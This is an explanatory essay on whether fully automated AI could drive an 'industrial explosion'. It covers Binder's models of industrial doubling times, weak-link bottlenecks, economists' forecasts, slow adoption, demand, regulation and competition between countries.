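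Physical technology also has less room to improve than software in some respects. The best metal plants already use fairly close to the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so most further gains would have to come from lighter designs, shorter construction times and new products. Even so, Davidson and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Factories and robots can keep multiplying even when invention stalls.

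If all industrial technology doubled in efficiency every one to four years, as Forethought's figures suggest for robots, shortening the doubling time from a year to a week would take roughly 6 to 23 years. Research that ran ten times as fast could do it in 7 to 28 months. But the recent progress in robots came partly from rising production rather than research, and mines and smelters may not improve as quickly.

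AI might design machines that double in weeks before industry has grown much, but there is no good estimate of how likely that is because few people have studied the question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a specific physical technology, assuming a certain number of AIs with certain equipment, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. According to Epoch AI, almost nobody is doing this.

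## The start from today's economy and the human limits on growth

Whatever technology it used, an industrial explosion would have to start with the factories that exist now, and most of them don't make the goods that rapid growth requires. Machinery's share of American output would have to rise about 16-fold to reach the mix of goods that would let the economy grow fastest. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, the economy would have too few machine tools and too little steel to double in a year.

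### A simple estimate of the first doubling

Suppose investors build a fully automated industrial sector inside the present economy. Each year they spend a share s of ordinary output Y on it, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If the sector can grow at a rate λ by itself, its capital K changes at

dK/dt = λK + sY.

If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is K = (sY/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1). Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If one unit of yearly output takes v units of capital, this happens when K = vY, which gives

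t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λv/s).

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing each year, and Binder treats this as the most that investors could divert. The table uses v = 3, roughly the ratio of capital to output in the whole American economy.

| Share of output diverted (s) | First doubling if λ = 0.6 | First doubling if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
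| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

Cutting the investment 130-fold less than triples the time when λ is 0.6, because the new sector soon builds most of its own machines.

A v of 3 is probably too high here because it counts houses as capital. A sector that grows at 0.6 per year and loses 7% of its capital to wear must produce two-thirds of its capital's value each year, so its v is about 1.5. With that figure, the first doubling takes three and a half years instead of four and a half. But the 13% now pays for new homes and for replacing worn-out equipment, so diverting all of it would let the rest of the economy run down.

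### The first doubling, industry by industry

The formula assumes that investors can turn money into machine tools at once. Binder drops this assumption in a model of the American economy. The model has 71 industries because solving it for all 398 would take too long. A computer program calculates at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. People keep consuming as much of everything as they do now, and new equipment has to come from what is left after consumption and upkeep.

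The program's exact goal hardly affects what it should build first. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in ten years should spend most of the decade building machine tools, steelworks and power plants, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the fastest route for a long drive usually uses the motorway, whatever the destination.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Energy output takes longest to grow because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Every industry uses energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years energy output takes to grow, excluding construction delays.

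| | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing priced, factories run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing priced, factories run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The maximum growth rate in this version of the model is 0.71 per year, a doubling in just under a year, so by the third doubling the economy has almost reached its best mix of industries.

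Delays considerably lengthen the first doubling. The next table shows how long energy output takes to double when factories run day and night, for different delays and different limits on the share of output invested.

| Most that the economy invests | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
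| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of output makes no difference, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't expand any faster.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for materials would speed up growth only a little. The United States has about $50 trillion of this capital, but people are using most of it, and the materials from a demolished house would help little in building a smelter. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

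In the model, about 20 million robots are at work after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds this broadly comparable with Epoch AI's study of robot supply chains. Binder takes the study to mean that producing 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible in 2030 if demand surged.

The model assumes that investors start redirecting money on the first day and make no mistakes, which makes the transition too fast. Starting with today's mix of industries has the opposite effect, because companies would probably have built many robot and machinery plants before full automation arrived. The model also leaves trade unchanged. A country that already makes a lot of machinery and metal, such as China, would presumably need less time to reach the best mix of industries, and it could sell machine tools to others.

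Binder expects the first years to look like an investment boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might employ more people than before.

Forethought describes a faster start, in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. This is hard to reconcile with Binder's model, where energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold even with robots doing all the work and no delays. A tenfold rise with human workers would require far less energy and equipment per unit of output. Better management alone could hardly achieve that, since in the average American manufacturing industry a plant at the 75th percentile of productivity produces only about 1.6 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 25th.

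### How much people would reinvest

After the first few doublings, the growth rate depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests. The standard model of saving compares a good today with the goods that it could become. If capital can grow at λ, waiting pays a return of λ. But people who will be richer later gain less from an extra good then. Let η be the percentage by which an extra good loses value when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra good falls at a rate of ηg. Impatience, written ρ, reduces the value of later goods further. People have no reason to save more or less when the return on waiting equals these two losses:

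λ = ρ + ηg, so g = (λ − ρ)/η.

With λ = 0.59, η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, growth is 0.33 per year and output doubles every 2.1 years. An impatience (ρ) of 0.1 is high by ordinary standards. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers higher values than usual because of the risk of political instability or catastrophe, which would give people less reason to save for later. Lowering ρ to 0.02 shortens the doubling time only to 1.8 years. Raising η to 3, with ρ still at 0.1, has a larger effect, lengthening the doubling time to over four years.

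Binder's simpler case, in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, doesn't depend on these parameters. Consumption would also double every 20 months, so high investment need not keep people poor for long. Suppose, for example, that growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested and would be 0.6 per year if people consumed nothing. A country that consumes 80% of its output then grows at 0.12 per year, and one that consumes 50% grows at 0.3. The second country's consumption starts lower but overtakes the first's after 2.6 years and is 2.6 times as high after eight years.

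People wouldn't necessarily choose to save half. The formula describes a single household that plans far ahead, while real saving depends on who owns the machines and what those owners want. For this reason, Binder doesn't use the formula in the transition model. A military race would raise saving, while attractive new products or fear of disaster would lower it.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) suggests saving could rise because AI capital shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. Their saving then funds more capital. But the economy can also settle in a state with little capital, and rational valuations of AI companies would keep it there. In this model, the first doubling depends partly on how optimistic investors are, because an over-optimistic boom can push the economy into a state with more capital, where it stays even after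 share prices fall.

A separate calculation suggests that growth could be fast even with ordinary saving. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much people would have to save for the economy to grow by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. If the computing to replace one worker costs about $15,000, as the paper estimates, they would have to save 20% of income, about as much as Western countries have saved in the past. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, they would have to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

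The result depends heavily on the price of computing. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, people would have to save all their income to reach 30% growth. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Everything so far assumes full automation. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another:

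Y = (ΣYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that is done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines did an infinite amount of every task except one, total output would equal the amount done of that one task.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain past American growth. They calculate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. But better machines help little while people still do the remaining tasks by hand. If companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with all the later improvements in existing kinds of machines.

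Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite around 2060. In an earlier version of the paper, they also consider a case where people always do a small set of tasks. Long-run growth then falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them.

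The historical part relies on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they themselves call heroic. The simulations also take the pace of automation from the past, so they can't show whether AI will change that pace. The paper agrees with Binder on the main point, since growth in its model explodes once machines take over the last weak links. They disagree about whether and when that will happen.

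Binder replies that if only a few tasks still need people, growth can continue considerably longer before it reaches a limit. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20, and every task takes the same amount of work. The workers from the other 19 can move to that one, giving it 20 times as many people. Production can then grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs short of workers.

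Growth is limited to 20-fold unless people also join from outside industry, and reaching that limit requires every worker to be able and willing to do the remaining tasks. If only half of them could learn these tasks, the limit would be about tenfold. The tasks might well require rare skills, such as diagnosing faults in a chip factory. Binder expects engineers to automate them before the economy has grown 20-fold, but the input-output calculation can't support that expectation about technology.

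Erdil and Besiroglu consider a less rigid economy, in which more of one task can partly make up for less of another. If f is the share of tasks that people still do, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
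| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |

The first column is Binder's case. Erdil and Besiroglu regard the middle column as pessimistic, because studies of capital and labour usually find elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. But Gechert and colleagues' corrected average was only 0.3, so the middle column may be closer to the truth. Within a production line, the first column may be closer still, because extra painting can't make up for missing welds. The largest numbers in the table aren't realistic for physical output, since solar power from all the land on Earth would allow only about a 330-fold increase.

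Unreliable AI would limit growth in the same way as tasks that machines can't do. If companies didn't trust AI to act alone, people would have to supervise it, and their supervision would become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly leave a quarter of tasks to people, though they consider it unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

### "A billion little bottlenecks"

The economist Matt Clancy makes a broader version of this objection in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), where he and Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would raise growth to about 20% a year for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

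Clancy points out that automation has gone on for a century without speeding up growth, and offers a simple explanation. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, so the people who did them can help with the rest. Suppose also that new ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work every year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to speed up, machines would have to take over tasks much faster, or all of them.

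Clancy doubts they will, because each part of the economy has its own obstacle. Robots may not manage some physical work. An AI may have to learn certain jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, since nobody has written down how to do them. Growing crops and running experiments take time. Professions require licences, and buildings require permission. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, adds nothing overall however much intelligence goes into it. Clancy expects these obstacles together to prevent explosive growth, but doesn't think any one of them would be enough.

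Besiroglu answers that past machines each automated a narrow task and needed costly changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Researchers could also save time by running experiments in parallel, for example launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy considers many of these answers speculative. Several of them assume that AI will be extremely powerful, which is part of what the two disagree about.

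Many of Clancy's obstacles matter little for Binder's question, because an industrial base can copy itself without lawyers, live concerts or advertising. But mines, smelters and machine shops do depend on physical dexterity, unwritten skills and building permits. Clancy's argument therefore applies to rapid growth in both GDP and machinery, but it is stronger against rapid growth in GDP.

### Why economists' forecasts are so much lower

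Most published forecasts don't consider AI that can replace workers generally. Acemoglu reaches the lowest forecast by multiplying a few estimates. In his calculation, AI could affect 20% of American tasks, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Each automated task would save 27% of its labour cost. After adjusting for labour's share of total costs, he finds that productivity would rise by no more than 0.71% over the decade.

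According to Cunningham's summaries, the International Monetary Fund's low forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States also assume that companies will automate 23% of the exposed tasks. The European Central Bank's low forecast also uses Acemoglu's framework. Because these forecasts are not independent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. The shared 23% assumption also describes AI as it was in about 2024.

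The two high forecasts start from very different assumptions. Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years, and get growth of 18% a year. GATE, an Epoch AI model that links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, projects 30% growth by 2035. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve*, calls GATE the most explicit forecast that allows for strong AI and notes how few others exist. But GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect growth of 30% a year in the United States over the next ten years.

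Some of the gap also comes from measuring different things. The economist Philip Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity", partly because new goods keep changing what it measures. A forecast of modest GDP growth could in principle be right even if the output of steel and electricity doubled every year.

### Slow adoption

New technologies often take decades to spread, and slow adoption could keep growth from becoming explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in world output, which would average only 12% a year if it took 80 years. But they think 30 to 40 years is the longest full automation would plausibly take to arrive once AI began to speed up growth. The same increase would then average 26–36% a year. Physical output has less room to grow, and a 330-fold increase over 35 years would average 18% a year.

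They add that the gains would come late. Automating some tasks raises output only a little while others remain weak links, and automating the last few lets the earlier automation take full effect. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce decades of modest growth followed by a sudden jump.

Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Generative AI has reached users faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a podcast discussion, describes its diffusion as "extraordinarily fast". But people can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a manufacturer has to buy robots, install them and reorganize its work.

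Slow adoption of robots by most companies would not prevent a new automated sector from growing beside them, provided that some companies automated an entire supply chain. The formula for the first doubling implies that this sector would match the rest of the economy in 12.5 years, even if investors put only 0.1% of output into it.

### Scarce land and capital

Cheap labour would make whatever remains scarce more expensive. One commenter on Forethought's research note argued that land and capital would become the bottlenecks once robots made labour cheap, as land was for much of European history.

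For capital, Binder's maximum growth rate already addresses the objection, because it measures how fast an automated economy can make machines and buildings. But no large economy has come close to that rate. A λ of 0.6 means growth of 82% a year, while Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. China had to rely on human workers, so its record doesn't set a limit for robots.

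Factories can't make land, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a large expansion. They judge it unlikely that land, energy or capital would prevent growth of 30% a year. They start with a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, then lower this figure because the known candidates all seem to have room to expand.

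A scarce resource such as mines could slow the first doublings without stopping later ones. The same commenter cited typical times of 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction, after more than a decade of exploration and studies. If the economy doubled every year, mines planned today would have to serve an economy 21 times as large when they opened. Forethought replies that companies could build mines in much larger batches, because mines are a small part of total capital. That works once geologists have found enough deposits, but it would be difficult during the first few years if they haven't.

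### Whether anyone would want so much

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" The reader argued that as long as people remain in control, output can grow only as fast as people's demand for things.

Ordinary wants would probably support the first three doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people would also need money to buy it, and another reader doubted they would have it if robots pushed down wages while the boom raised energy and material prices. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by about 85%. Most buyers would then be people who owned machines or received state payments, so demand would depend on how governments and owners shared the income.

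People would need a different motive for later doublings. Other readers suggested arms races or leaders' ambitions to remake the world to fit an ideology, because neither has a natural limit. The first reader answered that these are special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy. That seems right, since it's easy to see why people would want ten times as much physical output, but much less obvious why they would want 300 times as much and accept solar panels on most of the land.

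A related objection is that people prefer to get some things from other people. Chess fans, for example, watch human champions although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5–10% of tasks, and consider it very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Such preferences could make haircuts and live music a large share of GDP, but they wouldn't slow steel production.

### Regulation and competition between countries

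Governments could slow growth by refusing permits for factories, keeping robots out of certain jobs or restricting the training of AI. Even ordinary rules can have large effects. According to Cunningham, the International Monetary Fund estimated that European regulation could reduce the gains from AI by more than 30%, assuming the rules halved AI's use in the tasks they covered.

Binder expects rules to slow growth but doubts that they could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to keep every other country from adopting it, and Binder expects that at least one would try.

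Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect regulation to work less like that of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got both out of the country, and the government had given up on the bans by the 1840s.

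The English case shows that one country can't easily keep a profitable technology from others, but it is weak evidence about whether countries can restrain their own industry. Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument is that AI training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcing limits would take more and more surveillance. This applies much more to software than to factories, because nobody can hide a growing network of mines, smelters and solar fields from satellites. An agreement to limit industrial growth would therefore be easier to check than one to limit AI research.

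Whether competition would force countries to grow quickly is a separate dispute. Binder claims in Moorhouse's interview that competition makes restraint unstable, and Forethought warns that the leading country could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. The arithmetic supports them, because if two countries start equal and one grows at 0.6 per year while the other grows at 0.3, the first will be twice as large as the second in 2.3 years and 20 times as large in ten.

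But a large penalty for falling behind gives rivals a reason to make an agreement as well as a reason to race. Countries also only have to keep up with their rivals to be safe, and those rivals may be growing more slowly than they could. During the Cold War arms race of the late 1950s, the United States spent about a tenth of its output on its military, much less than it had during the Second World War.

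The advantage might also be temporary. A country whose industry doubled every year would fill its own land within about a decade, and a slower rival could then catch up. A head start is still dangerous because the leader could use it to take territory or stop the rival's growth. Competition therefore makes a complete and lasting halt unlikely, but it wouldn't necessarily lead any country to invest most of its output or accept the fastest possible growth.

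### From what is possible to what is likely

The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview rightly noted that Binder's analyses provide little evidence about how likely such growth is. The input-output tables don't show whether machines will be able to do every task, how much owners will reinvest or what governments will allow.

The calculation still rules out a general shortage of workers as a reason to expect slow growth under full automation, so anyone who expects slow growth would have to name a different limit. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* makes a similar point about research. If the number of minds doing science and engineering rose from millions to billions or trillions, it would be surprising if the economy didn't change.

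The few published probabilities are personal judgements. Clancy's estimate is 10–20% and Besiroglu's is 65%. Erdil and Besiroglu together consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives in that time. An earlier report by Tom Davidson put the chance at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the chances of each obstacle as if they were independent. AI that is very good at solving problems would probably overcome several obstacles at once, while less capable AI might leave several in place.

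All these estimates concern growth of 20–30% a year, which would double output every 2.6 to 3.8 years. Anyone who accepts one of them should assign a lower probability to output doubling every year, and a much lower one to it doubling every month.
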